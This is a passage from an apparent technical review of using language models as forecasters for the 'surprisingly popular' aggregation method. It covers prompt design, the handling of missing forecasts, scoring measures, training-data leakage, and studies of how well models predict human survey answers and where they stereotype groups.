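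A third arrangement is to ask for the answer alone, record it, and then request the forecast in the same conversation. The forecast can't influence the answer, and each forecast stays paired with its answer. The model could still adjust its forecast to match its answer. Comparing the average forecast with that of a second batch collected in fresh conversations can help detect this, though a gap of a few points, like the one between 92% and 94%, can be legitimate.

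The follow-up also leaves the model's reasoning in view. The operator can avoid this by starting a new conversation with only the question and the run's answer. This keeps the pairing but removes some of the evidence the forecast should draw on.

### Option order and wording

Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the options in their US survey questions. This changed 9.8% of the single answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 10.8% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5. Repeating the same prompt changed 1.1% and 2.6%, respectively. On World Values Survey questions, many of which have ten-point scales, reversing the order changed 14.3% of Sonnet's answers and 22.6% of Haiku's.

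Shifts of this size can decide the outcome of SP. Suppose YES gets 70% of the answers when it comes first and 56% when it comes second, and the average forecast is 60%. YES is surprisingly popular by 10 points in the first order but falls 4 points below the forecast in the second. Using each order for half of the runs gives an observed share of 63%, which is 3 points above the forecast. The forecast prompts need the same balancing, because stated percentages also depend on how the options are presented. Ahnert and colleagues varied the order and labelling of the options and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Stated percentages scored 0.60 for models with at least 32 billion parameters and 0.07 for the smallest models.

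The forecast prompt should also repeat the question exactly as the respondents saw it, including any extra instructions. For questions about future events, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked respondents to make their best prediction even if they weren't certain. In the forecast prompt, they warned that the answer might not be knowable but didn't mention this instruction. A forecaster might reasonably have expected more respondents to answer NO out of caution.

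Instructions about which probabilities to give can also shift the forecast. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) tells GPT-5-mini to avoid probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 unless the persona makes the other responses essentially impossible. This helps because a forecast of 0% can cause problems for the many-option rule. The instruction may also lower a justified forecast of 99%.

### Bad totals and missing replies

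Models' percentages don't always total 100. Kambhatla and colleagues rescale such forecasts and discard unusable ones. Rescaling is harmless when the total is 99 or 101. But if a model gives 70% YES and 40% NO, rescaling changes YES to 63.6%, when the model's actual forecast for YES may have been 70%, so it's safer to ask again.

Other errors come from the program that reads the replies. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues searched each reply for the word YES, an optional colon and then a whole number. Their pattern would read "YES:0.7" as 0%. If a model put only the word YES in bold, the formatting marks after it would keep the pattern from matching, and the program would treat the forecast as missing.

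Denisov-Blanch and colleagues set missing forecasts to 50%. This looks neutral, but it pulls the average towards 50%. If a fraction *m* of the forecasts is missing and the rest average *f*, the new average is (1 − *m*) × *f* + *m* × 50%. In the Philadelphia example, where YES has an observed share of 80% and valid forecasts average 92%, the results are:

| Forecasts missing | Average after filling | Surprise gap for YES | SP selects |
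|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.0% | −12.0 | NO |
| 10% | 87.8% | −7.8 | NO |
| 20% | 83.6% | −3.6 | NO |
| 30% | 79.4% | +0.6 | YES |
| 40% | 75.2% | +4.8 | YES |

SP switches to the wrong answer once more than 28.6% of the forecasts are missing.

When Chen and colleagues asked models to state probabilities, 57% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies were invalid on the US survey and 85% were invalid on the World Values Survey. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave invalid replies 40% of the time on the World Values Survey. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Llama model had no invalid replies. The limit of 100 tokens per reply may have contributed, since listing ten options with their probabilities uses much of it. Ahnert and colleagues used software that restricts the model to a fixed format, which prevents many of these failures.

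Default values can produce a result from no data. Under the rules that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe, a question with no readable answers gets an observed share of 50%. If its forecasts are unreadable too, their average also defaults to 50%, and SP returns NO because ties go to the second option. Such a question should count as having no result.

Dropping missing forecasts is better than filling them in, but it can bias the average if one camp's forecasts are missing more often. If half of the YES camp's forecasts are unreadable and all of the NO camp's are readable, the remaining forecasts average 90% instead of 92%. If answers and forecasts are paired, the operator can correct this by averaging each camp separately and weighting the two averages by the camps' observed shares: 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 80% = 92%.

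A quick check is to set every missing forecast to 0% and then to 100%. With 10% missing, the Philadelphia average would lie between 82.8% and 92.8%. Both are above the observed 80%, so the missing forecasts can't change the selection. With 20% missing, the range is 73.6% to 93.6%, which includes 80%, so the missing forecasts could change the selection.

### An example prompt pair

The following pair is for a panel of five models with 25 runs each. The answer prompt is:

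> Is Philadelphia the capital of the US state of Pennsylvania?
>
> Options: YES, NO
>
> Choose the option you think is correct, even if you are unsure. Reply with that one word only.

After recording the answer, the operator sends the forecast prompt in the same conversation:

> We put the question above to five language models: [names or short descriptions]. Each model answered it 25 times, in separate conversations and with the same instructions. Half of the conversations listed YES first and half listed NO first. Your own answer is one of the 125.
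>
> What percentage of the 125 answers do you expect to be YES, and what percentage NO? We are asking what these models answered, which may differ from what is correct. Use numbers from 0 to 100 that total 100, with one decimal place if needed.
>
> Reply only in this form: {"YES": number, "NO": number}

Half of the conversations list NO before YES in both the answer prompt and the forecast prompt. If a forecast reply is unreadable or its total is off by more than a point, the operator repeats the request once from the same recorded answer. If the second reply has either problem, the operator marks the forecast as missing. For separate runs, the forecast prompt would need to include the full question and answer instructions and omit the sentence about "your own answer".

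## Scoring forecasts against observed answers

An operator who has a forecast and a count of answers for each question can measure how far apart they are. For example, if respondents to a survey question with four options split 50, 30, 15 and 5%, and a model forecast 70, 20, 8 and 2%, the model ranked the options correctly but exaggerated the share of the most common answer.

The table compares this forecast with one that gives every option 25% and with an exact one. Lower is better in the first five rows, and the target is roughly 1 in the last two.

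| Measure | Forecast 70/20/8/2 | Equal shares | Exact forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.094 | 0.244 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.173 | 0.188 | 0.159 |
| Logarithmic score | 1.236 | 1.386 | 1.142 |
| Slope of observed on forecast | 0.60 | undefined | 1 |
| Entropy ratio | 0.75 | 1.21 | 1 |

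### Distances between shares

The total variation distance in the example is (20 + 10 + 7 + 3) / 2 = 20 points, or 0.20, so 20% of respondents would have to change their answers to match the forecast. The measure doesn't show which options are wrong or in which direction. It is also misleading if the forecast doesn't total 100%. A forecast of 0% for every option would get 0.50, which is better than many confident wrong forecasts get. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports this problem with a model that gave almost no probability to any valid answer.

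Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence multiplies each observed share by the natural logarithm of the observed share divided by the forecast share, and sums the results. In the example, the four terms are −0.168, 0.122, 0.094 and 0.046, which total 0.094 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping the forecast and observed shares changes the total to 0.086, so the order matters.

KL divergence is useful for detecting when a model underestimates minority answers. In an example from *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the language model PaLM-540b gave 0.5% to the answer that abortion is "always justifiable", which 12% of French respondents chose. That answer alone adds 0.38 nats to the divergence but only 0.06 to the total variation distance.

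The drawback is that a forecast of 0% for an option that anyone chose makes the divergence infinite. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) avoids this in its logarithmic scores by replacing every forecast with a mix of 99% the original forecast and 1% equal shares across the options. In the four-option example, this would raise a forecast of 0% for the last option to 0.25%, and that option would add 0.15 nats to the divergence. With a mix of only 0.1% equal shares, it would add 0.26 nats, so the operator should fix the percentage before looking at any scores.

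Some of the studies in the previous section used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is always finite but penalises errors on rare answers less heavily. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that models looked close to human security experts by this measure, but much worse by chi-square divergence, which heavily penalises relative errors on rare answers.

Wasserstein distance is for ordered options, such as "very likely" to "very unlikely". It measures how many steps along the scale the forecast's probability has to move to match the observed answers, and it is easiest to compute from running totals. The observed running totals are 50, 80 and 95%, and the forecast totals are 70, 90 and 98%. The differences of 20, 10 and 3 points add up to 0.33 steps. Moving 20 points from the first option to the second gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.20, while moving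 them to the fourth gives 0.60. Total variation distance is 0.20 in both cases.

The choice between these two measures can change a study's conclusion. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) simulated survey answers with base models, which haven't been trained to act as assistants. The models beat a baseline that gives every option an equal share in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 of 21 by total variation, because their answers often landed near the right option rather than on it. SP compares each option with the forecast for that option, so answers that land on a nearby option still count as errors. Total variation is therefore more relevant to SP.

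Some papers rescale Wasserstein distance so that 100 means the forecast and observed shares are identical, as Kambhatla and colleagues did in the results quoted earlier. The example forecast scores 89 on that scale, which is less impressive than it sounds because a forecast that gives every answer an equal share scores 75.

### Scores for individual answers

The Brier and logarithmic scores compare the forecast with each respondent's answer and then average over respondents. The Brier score uses squared differences, as in the previous section. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the share the forecast gave to the option the respondent chose.

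In the example, an exact forecast of the shares still gets a Brier score of 0.159 because it can't predict which respondents will choose which answer. The exaggerated forecast gets 0.173. The two scores are close because most of each reflects disagreement among respondents. The exaggerated forecast's logarithmic score exceeds the exact forecast's by 1.236 − 1.142 = 0.094, which is again the KL divergence.

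Both scores are proper, meaning forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually expect. Total variation is not proper, which matters for SP. In the Philadelphia example, people who answer YES think there is a 75% chance that everyone says YES and a 25% chance that 80% do. SP requires the average forecast, 95%. Their expected absolute error is then 7.5 points, but they could reduce it to 5 points by forecasting 100%. Their expected squared error is lower if they forecast 95% (75) than if they forecast 100% (100).

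An operator who picks forecasters by total variation would therefore favour the 100% forecast. If all YES respondents gave that forecast, the surprise gap would be zero on every question where everyone answers YES.

### The direction of the error

The signed error is the forecast share minus the observed share. In the example, the signed errors are +20, −10, −7 and −3 points. The errors within a question always add up to zero, so each option needs its own average over many questions.

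*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) describes a model that predicted 4% of residents would know nothing about one of the survey's subjects. In fact, 56% of them said they knew nothing, a signed error of −52 points. Underestimates like this are the worst kind of mistake for SP, because a wrong answer looks surprisingly popular if forecasters expect too few people to give it.

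The slope comes from regressing observed shares on forecast shares, with one data point per option. In the four-option example, the slope is 0.60, so a forecast 10 points higher goes with an observed share only 6 points higher. Over many questions, a slope below 1 suggests exaggeration, and one above 1 compression (forecasts too close to equal shares). Kambhatla and colleagues fit regressions to pairs of forecast and observed shares to correct forecasts.

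Random noise in the forecasts also pulls the slope below 1, so it helps to average several forecasts per question before fitting the regression. Forecasts can be biased even when the slope is 1. If every YES forecast is 10 points too low, the slope for YES is still 1 and the error appears only in the intercept. Pooling YES and NO in one regression can make that error harder to detect, because the NO forecasts are 10 points too high.

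Entropy measures how spread out a set of shares is. It is minus the sum of each share times its natural logarithm, which gives 0 when everyone agrees and 1.386 nats when four options have equal shares. The observed shares have an entropy of 1.142 nats and the forecast has 0.852. The ratio of forecast to observed entropy is therefore 0.75, and a ratio below 1 again suggests exaggeration.

But entropy doesn't depend on which option gets which share. A forecast of 5, 15, 30 and 50% that reverses the four observed shares has a total variation distance of 0.60, but its entropy ratio is exactly 1. A ratio above 1 can also be legitimate, because an uncertain forecaster should spread its forecast more than people spread their answers. In the Philadelphia example, the YES camp's ideal forecast of 95% has an entropy of 0.199 nats, while the observed shares average only 0.125 nats across the two possibilities.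 The ratio is therefore about 1.6 even though the camp has made no mistake.

### The noise floor

The observed shares come from a sample, so even a forecast that matches the population exactly will show some error. A share *p* among *n* respondents has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the observed share differs from the population share by about 0.8 standard errors on average. With 100 respondents, the standard errors in the example are 5.0, 4.6, 3.6 and 2.2 points. Their sum is 15.3, so the expected total variation distance is roughly 0.8 × 15.3 / 2 = 6.1 points, or 0.06.

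This noise floor is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of respondents, falling from about 0.12 with 25 answers to 0.03 with 400. The same forecast could therefore look far worse for a small group than for a large one. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a group with 15 survey respondents gives less stable shares than one with 350. In the four-option example, the noise floors for those groups would be about 0.16 and 0.03.

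Subtracting the floor from the measured distance overcorrects, because when a forecast is far from the truth, noise increases the gap about as often as it reduces it. The forecast of 70/20/8/2 would still have an average distance of about 0.20 from samples of 100 people, so subtracting 0.06 would make it look better than it is. Squared error is easier to correct. Sampling adds *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* to the expected squared error of each option, and the operator can subtract an estimate of that amount.

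An operator who has the original survey responses can also find the floor, the lowest distance that sampling allows, by resampling. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, repeatedly drew groups from the real respondents and measured the distance between each group's answers and the original shares. On about 500 US opinion questions, the floor was a Wasserstein distance of 0.031, and a forecast of equal shares for every answer scored 0.178. The best model they tested without extra training scored 0.138, closing 27% of the gap between equal shares and the floor.

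### What a forecast has to beat

Equal shares are the weakest baseline, though not a trivial one. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, built their score around it:

score = 100 × (1 − total variation of the forecast / total variation of equal shares).

The example gets 100 × (1 − 0.20/0.30) = 33. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for equal shares over a whole dataset, because the denominator is zero for any question on which people split evenly. Ten of the 45 models they tested scored below zero on average, so equal shares would have been a better forecast than theirs. More recent models can do considerably better. On the 59 economic questions that Grief-Albert and colleagues used, the average total variation distance was 0.271 for equal shares and 0.142 for Claude Opus 4.6's stated forecasts.

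The average shares on similar questions are often a much harder baseline to beat. Suppose other questions in the survey use the same four options and their answers average 45, 32, 16 and 7%. Using those averages as the forecast gives a total variation distance of 0.05 in the example, a quarter of the model's error. If a model's forecasts are less accurate than this baseline, they may reflect how people use a rating scale but little about the specific question.

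If other people have already answered the same question, the operator can use their answers as a stricter baseline. Chen and colleagues built a table of how people with given demographics answered each question, then compared it with models at predicting new respondents' answers. On the US survey, the table had a logarithmic score of about 0.81 and the four models had 0.84 to 1.03. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 14 models made to output a probability for every point on a rating scale, and all of them predicted individual answers worse than the answer frequencies of other respondents did.

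Another baseline is the model's own answers. The operator asks the model the question many times and uses the share of each answer as the forecast. If the model's stated forecast is no better than this baseline, it may only reflect the model's own opinion. The regression test for own-answer skew can examine this more closely. The baseline should be easy to beat for surveys of people, whose answers vary more than a model's, but it is much harder to beat for a panel of similar models that make the same mistakes.

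The last baseline is a second sample of real respondents. Two samples of 100 people would differ by about 0.09 in the four-option example, because both contain noise. A forecast with a smaller error predicts the first sample better than polling another 100 people would.

A comparison with real people can also expose a bad measure. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored models on a composite of answer shares, correlations between questions and several other properties. By that score, eight models resembled a group of 100 real people more closely than a second group of 100 real people did on average. On answer shares alone, the second group scored 0.99 out of 1 and no model exceeded 0.90. Noise in the composite's other parts at this sample size hid the difference.

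### Small errors that ruin SP

None of the distances above can establish whether a forecast is good enough for SP. Return to the 17 questions that look like the Philadelphia one, where everyone rightly answers YES on 12 and 80% wrongly do on the other 5. Compare two crowds of forecasters:

| | Average forecast on the 12 | Average forecast on the 5 | Mean total variation | Mean signed error for YES | SP correct |
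|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal respondents | 95% | 92% | 0.07 | 0 | 17 of 17 |
| Well-informed but slightly low | 98% | 78% | 0.02 | −2 points | 12 of 17 |

The second crowd's forecasts are more than three times as accurate, and they would also score better on squared error. But they always underestimate YES by 2 points, so YES is surprisingly popular on every question and SP does no better than a majority vote. The ideal respondents' errors are larger but in the right directions.

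An operator should report the average signed error for each option. With two options, the operator should also split this average by whether the forecast was above or below 50%. If forecasts are compressed toward 50% and YES wins as often as NO, the YES forecasts will be too low on half of the questions and too high on the other half, so the overall average can be zero.

Errors also need to be calculated separately for respondents who gave the majority answer and those who didn't. On the Philadelphia question, the average YES forecast could be 78% because every respondent forecasts 78%, or because the YES camp forecasts 95% and the NO camp 10%. The pooled signed error against the observed 80% is −2 points in both cases. In the first, everyone practically knows the result. In the second, the majority's forecast is 15 points too high and the informed minority's is 70 points too low, so a correction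 that suits one case would not suit the other.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model's training data contain the results it is supposed to forecast. It makes the model look accurate in tests on published surveys, but that accuracy may not carry over to new questions. For SP, leakage also removes the uncertainty that the surprise gap depends on.

The usual precaution is to test on surveys from after the model's training cutoff, as Ahnert and colleagues did with the 2025 German election. But developers don't always publish a cutoff, and stated cutoffs aren't always reliable. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore also checks whether the survey data came out after the model was released. Data from a US health survey came out in August 2025, after the release of both models tested on it. The 2025 German election data came out in June 2025, a month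 before one of the models, so the release dates can't strictly guarantee that this model hadn't seen the data.

A later survey is a weak test of a model's forecasts if it repeats old questions. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* found that people's answers to repeated questions were stable from year to year, so a model can forecast them well by recalling last year's results. The study's preregistered tests used 22 questions absent from the previous year's survey. Ten of these had appeared two years earlier, so the study repeated the tests on the other 12 and concluded that memory of earlier surveys didn't explain the model's performance.

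Asking a model to recall published results gives weaker evidence. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), when the prompts named the survey and allowed the reply "unknown", all 180 replies declined to give the published figures. When the prompts demanded a figure, naming the survey reduced the error by 0.54 points in one comparison and 1.57 in another. But the model wasn't simply reproducing the results. The survey found that 3.9% of people had been victims of a crime, while the model estimated 8.4% without the survey's name and 10.1% with it. It could still have been adjusting a partly recalled national figure.

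*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested whether 37 models could reproduce the wording of a Lithuanian questionnaire, and 22 of them never came close to reproducing it. Those models may still have been exposed to the English version, and a model could have learned the results without learning the exact wording.

Researchers also cite imperfect scores as evidence against memorisation. Hu and colleagues note that the best models scored only about 60 out of 100 on the US opinion data most likely to be in their training text. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) argues that a model that had memorised the survey results would give nearly exact figures for each country. Both arguments count against complete recall, but partial recall could also produce imperfect scores.

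Old surveys can make forecasts look less accurate than they are. Grief-Albert and colleagues used answers from 2019, but the models' training text runs to 2024 or 2025, so some of the measured error may reflect real changes in opinion since the survey.

The cleanest test uses new questions with unpublished results. This is easy with a panel of models, since an operator can write questions, poll the panel and score the forecasts on the same day. Testing forecasts of people's answers requires paying for a survey or holding back part of one.

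## How accurately models forecast human answers, and where they use stereotypes

Chen and colleagues ran one of the broadest recent tests of language models against real surveys. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which polls Americans on topics such as abortion, gun permits and trust in other people, and 16 from the World Values Survey (WVS), which covers 63 countries. For each question, they picked about 100 real respondents and described each one to a model by age, sex, education and a few other attributes. They asked the model for that person's answer in one prompt and for the probability of each option in another. Averaging the replies gives a forecast of the share of people who chose each option.

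Such a forecast can be right overall and badly wrong about groups within the population. Suppose two parties are equally large, and 55% of one and 45% of the other answer YES. A model that forecasts 80% and 20% gets the overall share of 50% right but makes the gap between the parties six times its actual size.

Chen and colleagues therefore also calculated how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains. The variance of an evenly split yes/no answer is 0.25. In the example, party explains 0.05² / 0.25 = 1% of the variation among real people and 0.30² / 0.25 = 36% of it in the forecasts. The difference, 0.35, is their stereotyping index. An index above zero means that the model overestimates how well the group predicts people's answers.

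The table shows the error in the overall shares, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the median stereotyping index. It leaves out the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, because most of its probability replies were unusable.

| Model | Survey | Divergence, single answers | Divergence, probabilities | Index, single answers | Index, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GSS | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.048 | 0.059 |
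| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GSS | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.081 | 0.104 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GSS | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.031 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | WVS | 0.382 | 0.046 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | WVS | 0.274 | 0.037 | 0.107 | 0.103 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | WVS | 0.293 | 0.046 | 0.136 | 0.054 |

Stated probabilities again gave much better overall shares than single answers. They more than halved the stereotyping index for Llama-3.3-70B on the WVS, but barely changed Sonnet's on the WVS and raised it on the GSS.

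Some of the largest distortions involve politics. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for the models. The proportion of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories.

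The models' predictions for individuals were also poor. A simple table of how people with the same demographics usually answer got 58.9% of the GSS answers right, and no model beat it. On the WVS, the table got 38.8% right and the best model 27.7%.

### Forecasts for a whole population

Chen and colleagues built their forecasts from individuals, but a model can also state the shares for a population directly. Grief-Albert and colleagues tried both approaches on 59 questions about the economy, for the US public and for six groups such as Democrats and Protestants. The open model Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct had an average total variation distance from the real shares of 0.185 when it stated percentages and 0.427 when it answered repeatedly as an imagined participant. The second result is worse than the 0.271 from giving every answer option an equal share, though some of the error comes from a second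 model that sorted the free-text answers into the survey's options. The study's other two post-trained models (base models trained further to become assistants) also did worse than equal shares as imagined participants.

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) asked six models to answer 60 international survey questions as randomly chosen people from 12 countries. Even after averaging over the six models, the forecast share for an answer was off by about 20 percentage points. On a four-option question, errors of that size add up to a total variation distance of 0.40, close to the distance Grief-Albert and colleagues found.

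Adding more models wouldn't help much. Zerhoudi calculated that 58% of the error variance was common to all six models, although they came from four different families. Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal this shared error.

Hu and colleagues' SimBench covers the widest range of questions, combining 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. The best of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 41 out of 100, where a forecast that gives every answer an equal share scores 0. By the same formula, Claude Opus 4.6's stated forecasts on the 59 economic questions would score about 48, though those questions cover a much narrower range.

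People aren't especially good at this task either. Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to estimate how groups such as Republicans or women had answered questions about opinions and books. The average total variation distance from the groups' actual answers was 0.250 for the workers' estimates and 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages. By 2024, a model could forecast answer shares at least as accurately as an ordinary online worker. Meister and colleagues find this unimpressive, because people are known to misjudge their political opponents' opinions.

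### More capable models

More capable models forecast better when they state the share of people who will give each answer. In SimBench, scores rose steadily with model size, and across eight models they correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Longer reasoning didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8 without it and 39.5 with a budget of 4,000 reasoning tokens.

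More capable models can be worse at playing individual people. In Chen and colleagues' test, Sonnet 4.6 had a higher stereotyping index than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on both surveys and with both prompts. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compared simulated and real participants in 15 social science studies. Three frontier models distorted the answer distributions more than a much smaller Qwen model did, and in one study their simulated participants all gave the same answer within each experimental condition. The paper presents a competing model, Chiron, so its developers had a reason to choose tests on which general models do badly, but the result fits the others.

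A newer release isn't necessarily an improvement either. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) gave models one real person's answers to a psychological questionnaire and asked them to fill in a different questionnaire as that person. They then tested whether the simulated people reproduced the correlations between questionnaires, rather than the share of people giving each answer. Across 139 pairs of questionnaires, the simulated correlations tracked the human ones fairly well (r = 0.70 to 0.73) in all three main models. But among three releases of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the newest did worst on two of the three headline measures. An operator who has tested one release should repeat the test before switching to the next.

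### Wrong direction, lost variety and exaggerated differences

A single accuracy figure can hide three different errors. A forecast may pick the wrong answer as the more common one, or place a group above the national figure when it is below. It may also understate disagreement within a group, or exaggerate the differences between groups.

An operator finds errors of direction by comparing the signs of the forecast and observed differences, ignoring differences small enough to be sampling noise. Chen and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the model had to identify the group with the most extreme view. Sonnet's single answers pointed to the wrong group in 50% of the GSS comparisons and 72% of the WVS ones. These error rates look worse than they are because when groups barely differ, which is most extreme is partly chance, and comparisons between countries had 63 candidates.

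Models can also lean toward the wrong answer for a whole population. Hu and colleagues found that on questions measuring manipulativeness, belief in conspiracy theories and sense of humour, even the best models often did worse than a forecast giving every answer an equal share. They suspect that training models to be agreeable and truthful makes it harder for them to represent people who aren't. The operator needs the signed errors to tell whether a model picked the wrong answer or was merely too confident in the right one, because either can produce a low score.

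Variance can hide a loss of variety in a model's answers. Lee and Wang asked Llama 3.1 to answer a six-item questionnaire with a five-point scale, without describing any person. It placed 60% of its answers on the midpoint and the rest on the two ends. The variance was similar to people's because the extreme answers made up for the missing second and fourth options, but the entropy was only 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for people. A simpler check is to count the options that a model never uses. In the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), all nine models left out answer categories that people use in the European Social Survey.

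Lee and Wang found that raising the temperature never restored nearly as much variety as giving the model a real person's answers, which raised the entropy to 2.01 bits.

Stated probabilities can also be too concentrated on one answer. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options instead of writing text. Jev often identified the most likely outcome but substantially overstated its probability, and it predicted vote shares less accurately than strong language models did. On ordinary test questions, however, its confidence matched its accuracy better than that of any language model in the comparison. Good calibration about whether its own answers are right therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will be well calibrated about how people's answers will split.

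The stereotyping index is the natural measure of exaggerated group differences, but it also rises when a model's answers vary too little within each group. For example, two equally large groups might average 2.8 and 3.2 on a five-point scale. If answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1, group membership explains 0.2² / (0.2² + 1²) = 4% of the variation. If the model gets both averages right but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.4, group membership explains 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.4²) = 20%. The index rises by 0.16 even though the model hasn't exaggerated the gap between the averages.

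Real results show the same effect. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) simulated Americans from three surveys, describing each by age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The table shows their results for a survey of online workers about issues such as climate policy, taxes and veterans' care. Each figure is the simulated value divided by the value for real people, so 1 would be a perfect match.

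| Model | Gap between the parties | Spread within a party | Variation explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

Gemma made the gap between the parties slightly smaller than Qwen did, but party explained more of the variation in Gemma's answers because its answers for members of the same party were so similar. An operator should therefore report the gap between parties separately from the spread within each party. Sampling noise can't account for these figures, because the ratio for variation explained by party was at most 1.20 when Bang and colleagues compared two samples of real people.

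GPT-6.1 Sol's extreme result may be partly due to the set-up. It answered all the questions for a simulated person in one reply, while the other two models answered each question separately. A model that has its earlier answers in context may give later answers that are more consistent with them.

The simulated people's answers on unrelated subjects were also too strongly correlated, at 1.6 to 4.6 times the level among real people across the three surveys. Raising the temperature or telling the model that people hold mixed views weakened these correlations, but only by making each simulated person more erratic. With these changes, Qwen's simulated people answered repeated questions only 33 to 59% as consistently as real people questioned ten days apart.

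Bang and colleagues cite earlier findings by Wang and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues that simulations flatten or caricature groups. Chen and colleagues say they found the opposite of flattening, by which they mean that the models didn't erase differences between groups. Bang and colleagues measured a different kind of flattening, the loss of variety within each group, so the two findings are compatible.

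### Where the errors come from

Models probably exaggerate differences between groups partly because of the text they learn from. Writers tend to describe groups by what sets them apart, and they rarely write about views that groups share, such as Democrats' and Republicans' similar feelings about banks. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model maps a description of a person to the typical answer for that sort of person, which would both exaggerate differences between groups and understate variety within them.

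But text can't be the whole explanation, because three base models, which had learned only to continue text, didn't exaggerate the differences between groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared these models with their post-trained versions, all simulating individual participants. The base models made the differences about 30% too small, while the post-trained versions made them roughly twice their real size. The base models were also better at ranking pairs of groups by how far apart they were, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained versions.

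This comparison doesn't show whether post-training itself causes the exaggeration, because the prompts also differed. The base models continued an interview transcript, while the post-trained ones followed an instruction to play a participant.

Post-training can reduce the variety of a model's answers. Suppose that 60% of people would answer A and 40% would answer B. A base model gets the best training score by giving A a probability of 60%, because training penalises it for every real answer it considers unlikely. Preference training instead rewards responses that people rate highly. If people rate A a little higher than B, a model gets the most reward by always answering A. Developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, so some variety usually remains.

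Hu and colleagues measured the effect on 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models (instruction tuning is their term for this kind of post-training). On questions where people mostly agreed, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement increased (correlation −0.94) and reached zero at an entropy of about 80% of the maximum, which for a yes/no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. On more divided questions, tuning made the forecasts worse.

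I would trust the pattern more than the exact crossing point. Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from the base models but asked the tuned models to state percentages, so part of the difference may be due to the format. A base model with vague probabilities will also look accurate on an evenly divided question, because its forecast is near equal shares. Their statistical breakdown attributes a 1.7-point loss to the reduced variety that comes with tuning and a 6.5-point gain to tuning's other effects, probably better instruction-following. So the tuned models were usually still the better choice for forecasting shares.

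Persona prompts can add to the problem by giving the model little information beyond one or two traits. Chen and colleagues' single-answer prompt has the model make its prediction "based only on this profile". A model that follows this instruction must base its answer on the listed traits, even when they are almost irrelevant to the question.

Meister and colleagues showed people summaries of 235 books and asked how likely they were to read them. On average, 12% of Democrats said "very likely" and 33% said "very unlikely". When models simulated Democrats, given only their party, the figures were 25% and 13%, which overstated their interest in reading the books. Showing the models how the group had answered five similar questions greatly reduced the error.

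Bang and colleagues added detail to the prompt, giving each simulated person a level of interest in politics, a set of personal values and some disagreements with their own party. They also adjusted the answers to match how each party's members had answered in a separate half of the real survey sample. With Qwen on the survey in the table, the correlation between unrelated issues fell to about the human level, and the simulated people's answers remained almost as consistent over time as real people's. This suggests the thin description was part of the cause, although their method changed several things at once.

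### Questions that models forecast well and badly

Models do best on ordinary survey questions about opinions, attitudes and how people see themselves. In SimBench, scores were lower on questions about choices, such as risky gambles and moral dilemmas. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found a similar difference. Simulations of attitudes averaged 66 out of 100 for agreement with earlier research on people, while those of behaviour averaged 56.

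Nearly all of this evidence concerns opinions, while most applications of SP involve questions with a correct answer. On such questions, the forecaster has to predict how many people will make a particular mistake. SimBench includes some factual questions, but a model that forecasts opinion surveys well may still fail to predict that most people will wrongly think Philadelphia is a state capital.

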